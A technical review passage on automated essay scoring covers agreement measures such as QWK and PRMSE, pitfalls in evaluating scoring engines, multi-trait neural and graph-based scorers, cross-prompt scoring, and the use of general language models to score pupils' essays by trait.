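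Williamson and colleagues wrote their guidelines for high-stakes tests in which machine scores complement human scores. If a human also scores every essay, the human score reduces the effect of the machine's errors. The same thresholds offer less protection against those errors when the machine gives the only score.

The machine in Table A has a QWK of 0.64, which is below 0.70, but 100 essays are too few to be sure it falls short. The margin of error at that sample size is roughly 0.11. A report that an engine passed with 0.71 is similarly hard to interpret without the number of essays scored.

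The first two checks can also conflict, especially for traits that humans find hard to score, such as content on the second MEWS writing task. The ceiling for a machine there was 0.72, so a machine would have to be almost perfect to reach the minimum of 0.70. The second check alone would accept a QWK of 0.42, 0.10 below the human figure. Dividing 0.42 by the ceiling gives a correlation of 0.58 with the true level, so the machine would account for only a third of the real differences between pupils in content. For organisation on the same task, the two checks set similar minimums, 0.70 and 0.67.

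Loukina, Madnani and colleagues (2020) show more generally in *Using PRMSE to evaluate automated scoring systems* that the quality of the human raters can distort the first two checks. They simulated 10,000 responses with known true scores, groups of raters who made random errors of different sizes, and a set of machine scores. The same machine scores correlated at 0.69 with the average of two raters when the raters correlated with each other at 0.40, and at 0.86 when the raters correlated at 0.80.

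The second check, which subtracts machine-human agreement from human-human agreement, didn't solve the problem. Machine-human agreement appeared to be higher by about 0.30 with the worst raters and by only 0.05 with the best. If an engine "agrees with humans better than humans agree with each other", the reason may therefore be poor raters.

The comparison is also uneven if the evaluator compares the machine with the average of two raters but compares the raters only with each other. An average contains less error than one rater's score, so it is easier to match. Under the simulation's assumptions, a machine that correlates at 0.74 with one typical rater would correlate at about 0.81 with the average of two. A fair comparison measures both the machine and a human rater against a single other rater.

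### Agreement with an error-free human score

A measure called proportional reduction in mean squared error (PRMSE) is meant to remove the raters' errors from the comparison. It compares the machine with the human true score, meaning the average that an essay would get from an unlimited number of trained raters:

$$\text{PRMSE} = 1 - \frac{\text{MSE}(M,T)}{\text{Var}(T)}$$

$T$ is the true score, $M$ is the machine's score, and $\text{MSE}(M,T)$ is the average squared difference between them. A PRMSE of 1 means the machine predicts true scores perfectly. At 0, it does no better than giving every essay the average score.

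Nobody can observe true scores, but an evaluator can estimate both parts of the fraction if some of the essays have two human scores. If the raters' errors are random and unrelated, half the average squared difference between their scores estimates the error variance of a single rater, $\sigma_e^2$. This error inflates both the machine's apparent errors and the spread of the human scores, so the evaluator subtracts it from each:

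$$\text{PRMSE} \approx 1 - \frac{\text{MSE}(M,H)-\sigma_e^2}{\text{Var}(H)-\sigma_e^2}$$

In Table A, $\text{MSE}(M,H)$ is 0.41 and $\text{Var}(H)$ is 0.60. Suppose the mean squared difference between the first rater's scores and a second rater's is 0.40. Then $\sigma_e^2$ is 0.20, and PRMSE is 1 − 0.21/0.40, or about 0.48. The two raters correlate at 0.67, so the machine's QWK of 0.64 is only slightly below human agreement, but the machine's scores remove less than half of the error from giving everyone the average score.

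Part of the shortfall comes from the machine's scale. Moving all its scores towards the average would raise PRMSE to about 0.62. No rescaling could raise it further, because the limit is the squared correlation between the machine's scores and the true scores, which depends on the information the engine extracts from the essays. A drawback of rescaling is that it leaves fewer essays with top or bottom scores.

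PRMSE matters most when agreement between human raters differs across the tests or traits being compared. The ETS guidelines illustrate this with case studies of an essay test and of short answers in social studies.

| ETS case study | QWK between two humans | QWK between machine and human | PRMSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essay, existing engine | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Essay, upgraded engine | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
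| Short answer 1 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| Short answer 2 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.68 |

The existing essay engine meets both of the 2012 checks on QWK, but its PRMSE is below 0.70. Its human raters were fairly consistent, so rater inconsistency explains little of its error. The engine for the second short answer fails the 0.70 check on QWK, yet its PRMSE is slightly higher than that of the existing essay engine, because most of its apparent disagreement with the human scores came from inconsistency among the raters. The engine for the first short answer performed badly even though it was trained on good human scores. Its SMD was −0.148, just inside the limit, which shows that an engine's average score can be close to the human average even when its individual scores are poor.

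In its guidelines, ETS treats a PRMSE of 0.70 as a minimum in most cases and regards machine and human scores as largely interchangeable above 0.95. Between these values, it asks for a higher PRMSE when the test has high stakes, when the machine's score makes up much of the result, or when there is little other evidence that the engine measures the right thing. By that reasoning, a trait score that someone reports or acts on separately needs a high PRMSE, because no other scores dilute its errors.

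Casabianca and colleagues tested how a lower PRMSE affects pupils' results. They added random errors to the machine scores for one question and recalculated the proficiency levels of 11,532 pupils. In a shortened version of the test, with 16 questions, this question was worth about 9% of the marks. With the original machine scores, 98.8% of pupils got the same level as with human scores. When the added errors lowered PRMSE to about 0.5, the share fell to about 90%. The experiment covered only one, unusually well-scored question, so the exact figures may not carry over to essays.

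The same paper mentions a question with a QWK of 0.86, an SMD of 0.01 and a PRMSE of only 0.25. If the assumptions behind PRMSE hold and all three figures come from the same scores on the same essays, this combination is impossible, because a QWK of 0.86 would put PRMSE above 0.4. The more likely explanations are that the scores were rounded for one measure but not the other, or that the double-scored answers did not represent the rest. A conflict this large is a reason to check the data before concluding that the engine scores poorly.

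To estimate PRMSE, Loukina and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 essays with two human scores, or perhaps 500 if the raters correlate above 0.65. When they used 100 essays and inconsistent raters, the estimates for a single machine varied by more than a point, and some exceeded 1, the highest possible true value. The double-scored essays must also be a random sample. If a second person reads only the doubtful ones, the evaluator will overestimate rater error, which makes the PRMSE estimate too high.

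These conditions rule out much of the public data on traits, including the single-rater scores in ASAP++. PRMSE also does not remove errors that raters share, such as a preference for long essays.

### Which essays to test on

An engine can match the scores of its training essays without having learned anything useful. In the extreme case, it could reach a QWK of 1 on those essays by storing each one with its score and looking the score up. Evaluators therefore need a held-out test set of scored essays that the developers did not use to build the engine. If the engine will score new writing tasks, the test set should include essays from tasks that the developers did not use at all.

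A test set can also overstate agreement if developers use it to choose between versions of an engine. Suppose 20 versions all have a true QWK of 0.60, and a developer tries each on the same 100 essays. Some will do better than others by chance. If chance affected each version independently, the best would reach about 0.7 on average. In practice the versions make many of the same errors, so the best result would be less inflated but still too high. The ETS guidelines advise comparing versions on separate essays and keeping the test set for the final choice.

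The same problem arises with general language models, even though they can score without training on human-scored essays. Someone who tries many wordings of the instruction and keeps the one whose scores agree best with the human scores has fitted the scorer to those essays. Li and colleagues found that many studies of these models reported several results, sometimes dozens, for different models or instructions, and that some reported only the best one. This was one reason they did not average the results across studies. The studies also used different measures, with 38 of the 65 reporting QWK values and 22 reporting only correlations, which tended to be slightly higher.

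Dropping essays on which the human raters disagreed also makes an engine look better. Suppose two raters agree on 70 of 100 essays, and the engine matches the final score on 56 of those 70 and on 12 of the other 30. The same engine scores give 68% exact agreement across all 100 essays, but 80% if the evaluator keeps only those on which the raters agreed.

There are two reasons to expect a gap of this kind. When raters disagree, the final score is less certain, so even a good machine will often miss it. These essays are also more likely to be borderline or unusual, and so harder to score. Foltz and colleagues found a similar link when they trained Pearson's engine on 87 writing tasks for pupils from fourth grade to high school. Exact agreement between humans ranged from 43% to 87% and correlated at 0.73 with the engine's agreement with the final human scores. This correlation is across tasks,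 so the link may be stronger or weaker for individual essays within a task.

In a live test, every pupil needs a score, including those whose essays raters disagree on. Evaluators should therefore keep those essays in the test set and use a further reading to settle their reference scores. If they leave any out, they should report how many, and the agreement with those essays included.

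## Scorers trained on human-scored essays

Two engines with the same QWK may compute a content score in quite different ways. One may add up counts of words and errors, while another turns the whole text into a list of numbers that nobody can interpret. An engine's design determines which properties of an essay can affect a trait score, and whether the score for one trait can change the score for another.

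### Measured features and a formula for each trait

The oldest design goes back to Page's 30 counts. The engine measures a set of features in each essay and combines them with a separate formula for each trait:

$$\hat{y}_t = b_{t0} + b_{t1}x_1 + b_{t2}x_2 + \dots$$

Here $\hat{y}_t$ is the predicted score for trait $t$, each $x$ is a feature, and each $b$ is a weight. For each trait separately, a fitting program finds the weights that bring the predictions closest to the human scores on the training essays, so spelling errors can count heavily towards conventions and hardly at all towards content.

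The pupil's essay about school hours has 100 words and 7 errors. Suppose an engine uses only these two features, with invented weights:

- Conventions: 2.4 + 0.005 × 100 − 0.25 × 7 = 1.15, which rounds to 1.
- Content: 0.7 + 0.013 × 100 − 0.02 × 7 = 1.86, which rounds to 2.

The teacher gave 1 for conventions and 3 for content. The engine also gives 1 for conventions, but it would give 2 for content to any essay with 100 words and 7 errors, whatever the pupil argued. Real engines measure dozens or hundreds of features, including readability, sentence structure, punctuation and tone, but few of these have much to do with whether an argument is good. Anyone can inspect the weights, which helps when a parent questions a score.

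### Neural encoders with one output per trait

A neural encoder converts a text into a list of numbers, called a representation, and learns from the human scores what those numbers should capture. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (Kumar, Mathias and colleagues, 2022) describes a typical encoder. It first replaces each word with 50 numbers that reflect how people use the word in other texts. Only the 4,000 most common words in the training essays have their own numbers, and all other words share a single "unknown" entry. A misspelling such as "trys" can therefore get the same numbers as a rare, well-chosen word.

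A filter then passes over the text five words at a time to pick up short patterns, and a weighted average of the results represents each sentence. The next layer processes the sentences in order, carrying information forward from one to the next, and another weighted average represents the whole essay. The engine combines the numbers in this essay representation into a value between 0 and 1, then converts it to the trait's scale. On a scale from 0 to 4, a value of 0.31 becomes 1.24, which rounds to 1.

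An engine can produce all the trait scores at once by attaching several of these final steps, each with its own weights, to one representation. The traits then share every step except the last.

Newer engines usually start from a language model such as BERT, trained on a large body of general text. BERT represents each word with numbers that depend on the words around it, so the "to" in "a problem to" gets different numbers from the "to" in "moved to ten". However, it accepts at most 512 words or pieces of words, and essays for the eighth ASAP task average about 650 words. If the developer cuts off the rest, the engine scores organisation without the conclusion. Chen, Tsai and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Ordered Scoring Experts for Cross-prompt Essay Trait Scoring*, instead divide each essay into chunks of several sizes and encode those too.

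### Engines that link the traits

In the designs so far, the engine calculates each trait's score without using the other scores. Trait attention adds a direct link. The engine builds a representation $h_t$ for each trait, then mixes the representations of the other traits:

$$h'_t = \sum_{j \neq t} \alpha_{tj} h_j$$

The weights $\alpha_{tj}$ are positive and add up to 1. For organisation, the engine might give content a weight of 0.7 in the mixture and conventions a weight of 0.3. It then scores organisation from both $h_t$ and $h'_t$, so signs of strong content can raise the organisation score.

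ArTS, a system from 2024, links the traits by producing their scores one after another. It uses a language model called T5, which writes the scores out as text in a fixed order. Voice and style come first, conventions comes before organisation, and content and the overall score come last. Each score depends on the essay and on the scores already written:

$$P(s_1, \dots, s_T \mid \text{essay}) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(s_t \mid \text{essay}, s_1, \dots, s_{t-1})$$

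A low conventions score can therefore lower the content score, but a high content score cannot raise the conventions score. An error early in the sequence can also affect every later score.

SaMRL adds reinforcement learning to ArTS so that the engine can be trained on QWK. Ordinary training needs a measure that changes smoothly with each small adjustment to the engine, but QWK jumps as scores move from one whole number to the next. In reinforcement learning, the engine produces scores, the training program calculates a reward from QWK and the squared errors, and the engine becomes more likely to produce outputs with high rewards. However, Doewes and colleagues showed that QWK can rise without any more scores being correct, so an evaluator should also test such an engine on a measure that was not used as its reward.

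In RMTS, a general language model writes an explanation of how the essay fits the rubric for each trait, and a smaller model learns to score from the essay and the explanations. A plausible explanation is not evidence that a score is right, though teachers may like having one. *A Unified Framework to Elicit Structured Feedback for Interpretable Multi-Trait Essay Scoring* (2026) describes a system for Chinese essays in which the model that writes the training comments receives the trait scores along with the essay, so its comments justify scores that people have already given. An engine trained on such comments could learn to write equally fluent justifications for wrong scores.

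GAT-AES, the graph model of Li and Ng, represents an essay as a network of nodes. Some nodes hold information from BERT's representation of the text, others hold measured features, and there is one node for each trait. Every text and feature node has a link to every trait node, and all the trait nodes have links to each other. The engine updates each node from its neighbours:

$$h_u^{\text{new}} = \sigma\Big(\sum_{v} \alpha_{uv} W h_v\Big)$$

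Here $h_v$ is the list of numbers at a neighbouring node $v$, $W$ is a learned transformation, $\sigma$ is a fixed function, and $\alpha_{uv}$ is the weight the engine gives to that neighbour for this essay. The engine applies this update twice. Each trait node starts with the same numbers for every essay, so in the first round it receives information about the essay only from the text and the features. In the second round, the organisation node can also use what the content node received in the first. A final step converts each trait node's numbers into a score.

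GAT-AES's feature selection works against separate trait scores. Li and Ng began with 1,535 measured features and kept those that correlated at 0.2 or more with the overall score, which would have excluded any feature that was useful for a single trait but only weakly related to the overall score.

*Trait-Aware Policy Optimization for Autoregressive Multi-Trait Essay Scoring* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) introduces TAPO, the newest of these systems. Like ArTS, it writes out the scores in order. Its input includes the full text of the writing task and a description of each trait, whereas ArTS used only a task number and trait names. In the reinforcement learning stage, TAPO produces four sets of scores for an essay and compares their rewards. Standard methods give one reward to a whole set, even if only the organisation score is wrong. TAPO adds a separate reward for each trait, so training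 can correct that score without penalising the others.

### Agreement on known writing tasks

Most researchers compare these engines on ASAP++, using writing tasks for which the engine has training essays. They divide the essays into five parts, train an engine on some parts and test it on another, and repeat this until every part has been used for testing. The table shows the average QWK for each trait. The figures for TAPO come from Wang and colleagues and the rest from Li and Ng. HISK is an early system that compares essays by the short strings of characters they share. The LSTM columns are for encoders like the one Kumar and colleagues describe, trained either separately for each trait or jointly for all of them.

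| Trait | HISK | Separate LSTMs | Joint LSTM | ArTS | SaMRL | RMTS (rerun) | GAT-AES | TAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content | 0.679 | 0.707 | 0.685 | 0.730 | 0.735 | 0.720 | 0.742 | 0.760 |
| Adherence to the task | 0.697 | 0.731 | 0.701 | 0.751 | 0.751 | 0.739 | 0.749 | 0.764 |
| Language | 0.605 | 0.640 | 0.604 | 0.698 | 0.703 | 0.695 | 0.687 | 0.712 |
| Narrativity | 0.659 | 0.699 | 0.668 | 0.725 | 0.728 | 0.730 | 0.726 | 0.734 |
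| Organisation | 0.610 | 0.649 | 0.615 | 0.672 | 0.682 | 0.665 | 0.694 | 0.714 |
| Conventions | 0.527 | 0.605 | 0.560 | 0.668 | 0.685 | 0.656 | 0.686 | 0.728 |
| Word choice | 0.579 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.679 | 0.688 | 0.684 | 0.709 | 0.725 |
| Sentence fluency | 0.553 | 0.612 | 0.598 | 0.678 | 0.691 | 0.672 | 0.692 | 0.711 |
| Style | 0.609 | 0.659 | 0.632 | 0.721 | 0.710 | 0.685 | 0.699 | 0.717 |
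| Voice | 0.489 | 0.544 | 0.582 | 0.570 | 0.627 | 0.609 | 0.649 | 0.642 |
| Overall score | 0.718 | 0.750 | 0.764 | 0.754 | 0.754 | 0.729 | 0.771 | 0.777 |
| Average | 0.611 | 0.656 | 0.638 | 0.695 | 0.705 | 0.689 | 0.710 | 0.726 |

RMTS's developers reported an average of 0.708. When Li and Ng ran the developers' code, they got 0.689, statistically indistinguishable from the 0.687 they got from a plain T5 model with one output per trait and no rationales. A single rerun can go wrong, but until someone reproduces the higher figure, there is little evidence that the rationales improve scoring.

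Much of the progress since HISK came from pretrained language models rather than from modeling links between traits. A plain BERT model with measured features and one output per trait averaged 0.692 in Li and Ng's tests, up from HISK's 0.611. Trait attention raised the average to 0.700, and the graph raised it to 0.710. Both gains were statistically significant but small compared with the improvement from HISK to BERT.

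TAPO's average similarly fell from 0.726 to 0.716 when Wang and colleagues removed the text of the writing task and the trait descriptions from its input. Most of its lead over GAT-AES therefore comes from information that every human rater has. Removing the separate rewards for each trait lowered the average only to 0.721.

*PsyScore*, also from 2026, reports a higher average of 0.735. It estimates the pupil's ability on each trait and converts it into a probability for each score, much as the Rasch model does. The average is not directly comparable with the others, because PsyScore divides the essays differently and averages the results of five trained models. Some of its comparison figures also seem to be mislabelled. Its row for ArTS, for example, matches Wang and colleagues' figures for another system, DualTrans, on every trait.

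An average of this kind is also a crude basis for choosing an engine. It weights the voice trait, scored on 723 essays from one task, the same as content, scored on all 12,978. It includes the overall score, which is not a trait. A school that wants to report organisation should look at the organisation row, preferably for tasks like its own.

A scorer can have a good QWK and still give many essays a different score from the human's. GAT-AES matched the human score for organisation exactly on 49% of essays. Across the traits, it matched exactly on 46% to 60% and came within one point on 92% to 98%. Li and Ng point out that neighbouring scores in the rubrics sometimes differ by little more than an adjective. GAT-AES never receives the rubric, so it has to infer the difference between a 5 and a 6 from examples.

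ASAP++ may also make engines look better than they would on other essays. Li and Ng found that engines predicting the overall score generally agreed better with humans on ASAP than on ICLE++. On the part of ELLIPSE released for a public competition, TAPO averaged 0.644, from 0.603 for cohesion to 0.682 for conventions.

### MEWS, where human agreement is known

One person gave most of the trait scores in ASAP++, so nobody can say whether 0.714 for organisation is close to what a second human would achieve. The MEWS essays allow that comparison. In 2024, researchers tested several automated scorers on them, including a regression on measured features, a network using DistilBERT (a smaller version of BERT), and a hybrid network using both kinds of input.

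| MEWS trait | Feature regression | DistilBERT | Hybrid | Two humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content, first task | 0.423 | 0.396 | 0.463 | 0.66 |
| Content, second task | 0.435 | 0.355 | 0.376 | 0.52 |
| Organisation, first task | 0.509 | 0.171 | 0.521 | 0.68 |
| Organisation, second task | 0.507 | 0.192 | 0.528 | 0.77 |
| Language quality, first task | 0.662 | 0.556 | 0.698 | 0.71 |
| Language quality, second task | 0.654 | 0.667 | 0.723 | 0.72 |

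The hybrid matched human agreement on language quality but fell well short of it on content and organisation. On content for the second task, it did worse than the simple regression. DistilBERT is small and old by the standards of 2026, so a current engine might well do better. The results still show the risk of judging an engine by its average, because a school that saw only the hybrid's language results would not have known how poor its content scores were.

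On the second task, the engines were about equally weak at scoring content and organisation. Content looks closer to the human level because the raters disagreed more about it, which also lowered the highest figure a machine could reach. If each reference score is about as reliable as one rater's, the best machine figure was about 60% of that maximum for both traits, compared with 85% for language quality.

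DistilBERT's very low figures for organisation may be due to its representation of a text, which contains little information about layout, whereas the measured features include the number of paragraphs. Adding length features raised agreement on organisation more than adding any other kind of feature. However, this means that part of an organisation score may depend on how much a pupil wrote and how often they started a new paragraph.

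### One engine for all traits, or one for each

A developer can train a separate engine for each trait or a joint engine for all of them. Joint training is quicker. With one type of encoder, Kumar and colleagues needed 41 hours to train separate engines for all traits and the overall score, and 11 hours to train a joint engine. Separate engines are easier to maintain, because a testing programme that changes its conventions rubric can retrain the conventions engine without changing the content scores.

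The evidence is mixed on whether joint engines score traits more accurately than separate ones. In Kumar and colleagues' tests, separate engines agreed more closely with human trait scores than did a joint engine trained mainly to predict the overall score. A joint engine did better than the separate ones only when the researchers trained it once for each trait, with that trait as the main target and the other scores as supporting targets, which lost the time saved by joint scoring. Wang and colleagues compared TAPO with versions of the same model that produce one trait score at a time. The best of these averaged 0.723 across traits and TAPO averaged 0.726, a difference that was not statistically significant.

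Li and Ng's graph-based scorer gives clearer evidence that links between traits raise agreement. Removing the links between its trait nodes lowered average agreement from 0.710 to 0.696. Agreement on voice fell from 0.649 to 0.593 and on conventions from 0.686 to 0.653. Agreement on content hardly changed, and agreement on narrativity and language rose slightly.

Such a gain has two possible explanations. Pupils who organise their essays well often punctuate well too, so doing well on one trait is some evidence of doing well on another. The halo effect may also have made the human scores for different traits more similar. An engine that links traits can learn either pattern, and both improve its QWK.

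Either pattern can harm a pupil with uneven skills. Suppose most training essays with a 1 for conventions had a 1 or 2 for content. If the essay on school hours is borderline between 2 and 3 for content in a linked engine, the essay's spelling errors can tip the result to 2. Using spelling this way makes the engine more accurate across all pupils, but it removes the contrast between content and conventions that the teacher wanted to know about.

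Some engines encourage similar scores directly. Do, Kim and Lee (2023), in *Prompt- and Trait Relation-aware Cross-prompt Essay Trait Scoring*, introduced a penalty called trait-similarity loss, which Chen and colleagues also use. For each pair of traits $j$ and $k$, it is:

$$\text{penalty} = \begin{cases} 1 - \cos(\hat{y}_j, \hat{y}_k) & \text{if the human scores correlate at or above a threshold} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

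Here $\hat{y}_j$ and $\hat{y}_k$ are lists of predicted scores for the same essays, and $\cos$ measures how closely the two lists point in the same direction. Suppose an engine gives three essays 3, 1 and 2 for content, and 1, 3 and 2 for organisation. The cosine is 10/14, or 0.71, so the penalty is 0.29. If it gave 3, 1 and 2 for both traits, the penalty would be zero. The engine also has to match the human scores, so it can't just copy one trait's scores to another. But where an essay's text leaves a score uncertain, the penalty favours trait scores that rise and fall together.

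TAPO includes a reward that seems to do the opposite. The engine loses reward if humans scored content higher than conventions, relative to each trait's scale, and it reverses that order. This rule does not penalize a flat profile, in which both traits get the same relative score.

Training a separate engine for each trait does not solve the problem either. If a rater's general impression affected the organisation scores, an engine trained only on those scores will learn that impression too. To find out how much of the gain from linked traits is real, researchers would need essays on which different people scored different traits. If a linked engine still did better on those essays, halo could not be the reason. None of the four main public collections allows this test, because in each one a rater scored every trait of an essay.

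### Writing tasks the engine has not met

All the results so far come from tasks with human-scored training essays, which a teacher who sets a new question does not have. Researchers imitate this situation with ASAP++ by training an engine on seven of the tasks, testing it on the eighth, and repeating this for each task.

*TRATES* (Eltanbouly, Albatarni and Elsayed, 2025), one of the more successful systems, uses a language model to extract features from an essay and a small regression network to score the essay from them. The language model first turns the rubric for a trait into questions, such as how logically the ideas follow one another. Organisation on the first ASAP task has 25 questions. The model answers each question about the essay with high, medium or low, which are converted to 3, 2 and 1. The network combines these answers with general measures of the text and facts about the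 task, such as the expected length and the pupils' grade. It learns separate weights for each trait.

The table compares TRATES on new tasks, using the language model that gave the best average, with TAPO on known tasks.

| Trait | Known tasks (TAPO) | New tasks (TRATES) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | 0.760 | 0.636 | 0.124 |
| Adherence to the task | 0.764 | 0.624 | 0.140 |
| Language | 0.712 | 0.608 | 0.104 |
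| Narrativity | 0.734 | 0.668 | 0.066 |
| Organisation | 0.714 | 0.518 | 0.196 |
| Conventions | 0.728 | 0.501 | 0.227 |
| Word choice | 0.725 | 0.593 | 0.132 |
| Sentence fluency | 0.711 | 0.612 | 0.099 |
| Average of these traits | 0.731 | 0.595 | 0.136 |

Part of the difference comes from comparing two different systems. But the earlier systems that Eltanbouly and colleagues tested against did no better on new tasks. Do and colleagues' engine averaged 0.575, and one built from measured features averaged 0.529.

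The largest drop is in conventions, which is surprising, since spelling rules don't change with the topic. Eltanbouly and colleagues suggest that this may be because the tasks scored for conventions and organisation vary especially widely in grade level and type of essay. Their scales also differ, so an engine may count a seventh-grader's errors correctly and still give the wrong score for that grade and scale. Leaving out one task can also remove much of the training data for a type of writing. ASAP has only two narrative tasks, so an engine tested on one of them has only the other to learn narrative scoring from.

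The pattern is different in MEWS, where both tasks use the same rubric and similar pupils wrote the essays. On essays from the second task, training the hybrid on the first task instead of the second lowered its QWK from 0.38 to 0.16 for content, from 0.53 to 0.43 for organisation and from 0.72 to 0.59 for language quality. In the opposite direction, content fell from 0.46 to 0.30, and the other two traits fell by 0.06 or less. A change of topic therefore seems to reduce agreement most for content, because the ideas and words that mark a good answer change with the question. A change of scale, grade or rubric can reduce agreement on any trait, including conventions.

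Removing the questions generated from the rubric lowered TRATES's average QWK on ASAP++ by 0.076, with the largest drops in language and narrativity. For organisation, removing the questions lowered QWK by only 0.022, while removing counts of parts of speech and punctuation lowered it by 0.073. The organisation score therefore depended more on those counts than on answers about how the essay was organised, even though the system was built around the rubric.

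TRATES averaged 0.53 on new tasks in ELLIPSE, with trait averages from 0.51 for grammar to 0.56 for conventions. Results for individual tasks ranged from 0.25 to 0.87, though chance explains some of that range because each task has only about 150 essays. Still, a school that adopts such an engine for a new task cannot tell from the average how well the engine will score that task. It needs people to score a sample of the new essays first.

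*MAPLE* (Albatarni, Bashendy and colleagues, 2026) has since improved on these results by comparing each new essay with typical essays at each score. Its engine averages the representations of all training essays that got, say, a 3 for grammar, and does the same for every other score. A new essay gets the score whose average is closest to its own representation. On new tasks, this raised QWK over strong earlier systems by 0.085 on ELLIPSE and by 0.03 on LAILA, a collection of 7,859 Arabic essays by high school pupils. On ASAP, it improved the scoring of only some traits. ASAP's scoring scales differ between tasks, so some scores on a new task's scale may have no training essays to average.

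Unscored essays from the new task may also help an engine adapt to it, and a teacher has 30 of them once a class hands in its work. Li and Ng (2026) examine this approach in *Cross-Prompt Automated Essay Scoring of Multiple Traits* and present it as a starting point for classroom use. The method doesn't suit a pupil who wants a score before the rest of the class has finished.

Sometimes the rubric is new as well. *When Rubrics Change* (2026) tests this case with 500 student essays scored under six rubrics for critical thinking, leaving one rubric out of training each time. Scores for the same essays under the other rubrics improved predictions for the omitted one, and more of these scores improved them further. A school system that revises its rubric may therefore get some use from its old scores, but it would still need new human scores to check whether the engine applies the revised rubric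 correctly.

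## General language models as trait scorers

Unlike a trained engine, a general language model such as GPT, Claude or Llama needs only a written instruction to score an essay. A teacher can paste in the essay on school hours, ask for marks on content, organisation and conventions, and get them within seconds.

The model writes its answer one word, or piece of a word, at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next piece, based on the instruction, the essay and what it has already written. When it reaches the organisation score, it might give "2" a probability of 0.6 and "3" a probability of 0.3. The score depends on the wording of the instruction as well as on the essay. There is no formula for each trait that anyone could inspect.

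### Ways of getting trait scores

The shortest instruction lists only the traits and the scale, so the difference between a 2 and a 3 for organisation depends on the model's training. A teacher can instead paste in the full rubric, which should tie the scores to the school's own definitions.

Some longer instructions also include scored essays. The one in *Beyond Holistic Scores* includes the writers' age (13), a definition of one trait, and a description and example essay for each score level. The model must then give a justification, a score and a level of confidence. Asking for the justification and confidence level improved agreement with human scores. With more than one example per level, small models often produced garbled answers and much worse scores. In *LLMs Do Not Grade Essays Like Humans* (Mathew, Taher and colleagues, 2026), adding two scored essays helped modestly with some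 models and sets of essays but not with others.

Another method is to score one trait per request. In *Prompting Large Language Models for Zero-shot Essay Scoring via Multi-trait Specialization*, Lee, Cai and colleagues (2024) first had ChatGPT turn a rubric into four traits with scoring criteria. In a separate conversation for each trait, the scoring model then quoted and commented on relevant passages before giving a score from 0 to 10. A final step averaged the four scores and rescaled the averages to span the test's score range.

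On the ASAP essays, this method raised the average QWK of a small Llama 2 model from 0.21 to 0.56, compared with asking for one overall score directly. ChatGPT gained only 0.02. Lee and colleagues measured agreement only on the overall score, so the gain does not show that the trait scores were right. Stretching the scores may also account for part of the gain, since it corrects a model that is too severe or avoids the ends of the scale. A drawback for schools is that stretching makes a pupil's mark depend on which other essays are in the batch.

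There is better evidence that separate requests make trait scores more independent. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models score practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's school-leaving exam, on five traits worth up to 200 points each. When six of the cheaper models scored each trait in a separate request, a measure of the halo effect roughly halved, from 0.31 to 0.16.

Developers can also fine-tune a general model by continuing its training on human-scored essays. *Creating and Evaluating K-12 GenAI Assessment Graders Through Context Engineering* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier results in which fine-tuning raised GPT-3.5's QWK from 0.02–0.33 to 0.61–0.86. Like other trained scorers, a fine-tuned model needs scored essays and may do worse on new writing tasks.

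The last method avoids scales altogether. In comparative judgement, a judge sees two essays and picks the better one, and a statistical model turns many such choices into a measure of each essay's quality. In a common version, essay A beats essay B with probability

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{a}}{e^{a}+e^{b}}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the qualities of the two essays. If $a$ exceeds $b$ by 1.1, A should win about 75% of the time.

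No More Marking, a company that runs comparative judgement for schools, now uses language models as judges alongside people. Using the company's own data, Christodoulou and Wheadon (2026) report in *The black box of AI assessment* that the models agree with human judges on 82% to 83% of pairs of creative writing, while two humans agree on about 85%. In Australian schools, the models' results for Years 2 to 6 also rose with age, quickly at first and then more slowly, as expected from research on writing development.

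This is some of the little evidence on primary pupils, but it concerns overall quality. A school could ask a model which of two essays is better organised, though the company's figures don't show how well that would work. The school would also need essays with known marks to convert the resulting ranking into rubric scores.

### Trait names or a full rubric?

Kucia and colleagues compared the two simplest instructions, bare trait names and the full rubric. They tested five open models, which anyone can download: Llama 3.1 in three sizes (8, 70 and 405 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS in two (20 and 120 billion). None had further training on essays.

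The models scored three sets of essays. ASAP 2.0 contains 24,728 persuasive essays by American pupils in grades 6 to 10, each with one overall score from 1 to 6. ELLIPSE and DREsS have trait scores from 1 to 5, and DREsS includes university essays. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 70B, the model whose scores agreed best with human scores. "Error" is the mean signed error, and "spread" is the standard deviation of the scores.

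| Score | QWK, names only | QWK, full rubric | Error, names only | Error, full rubric | Human spread | Model spread, names only | Model spread, full rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP 2.0, overall | 0.533 | 0.601 | −0.39 | −0.05 | 1.01 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| ELLIPSE, cohesion | 0.566 | 0.412 | −0.12 | −0.55 | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| ELLIPSE, syntax | 0.414 | 0.265 | −0.48 | −0.73 | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
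| ELLIPSE, vocabulary | 0.278 | 0.236 | −0.55 | −0.67 | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| ELLIPSE, phraseology | 0.247 | 0.132 | −0.74 | −1.07 | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.39 |
| ELLIPSE, conventions | 0.219 | 0.200 | −1.05 | −1.03 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| ELLIPSE, grammar | 0.203 | 0.163 | −1.04 | −0.95 | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.37 |
| DREsS, language | 0.458 | 0.414 | −0.50 | −0.62 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| DREsS, organisation | 0.393 | 0.362 | −0.24 | −0.40 | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
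| DREsS, content | 0.391 | 0.407 | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

The model reached a QWK of 0.601 for overall quality with the full rubric. Its trait scores agreed less well with human scores, and QWK on ELLIPSE ranged from 0.566 for cohesion to 0.203 for grammar with only the trait names. For grammar and conventions, the model's scores were about a full point below the human scores. Disagreement between the human raters does not explain this, because they agreed slightly more on grammar than on cohesion.

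One possible reason, Kucia and colleagues suggest, is that the instruction did not mention the writers' age or that they were learning English. The model may have compared them with fluent adults, while the human raters were experienced teachers of English learners.

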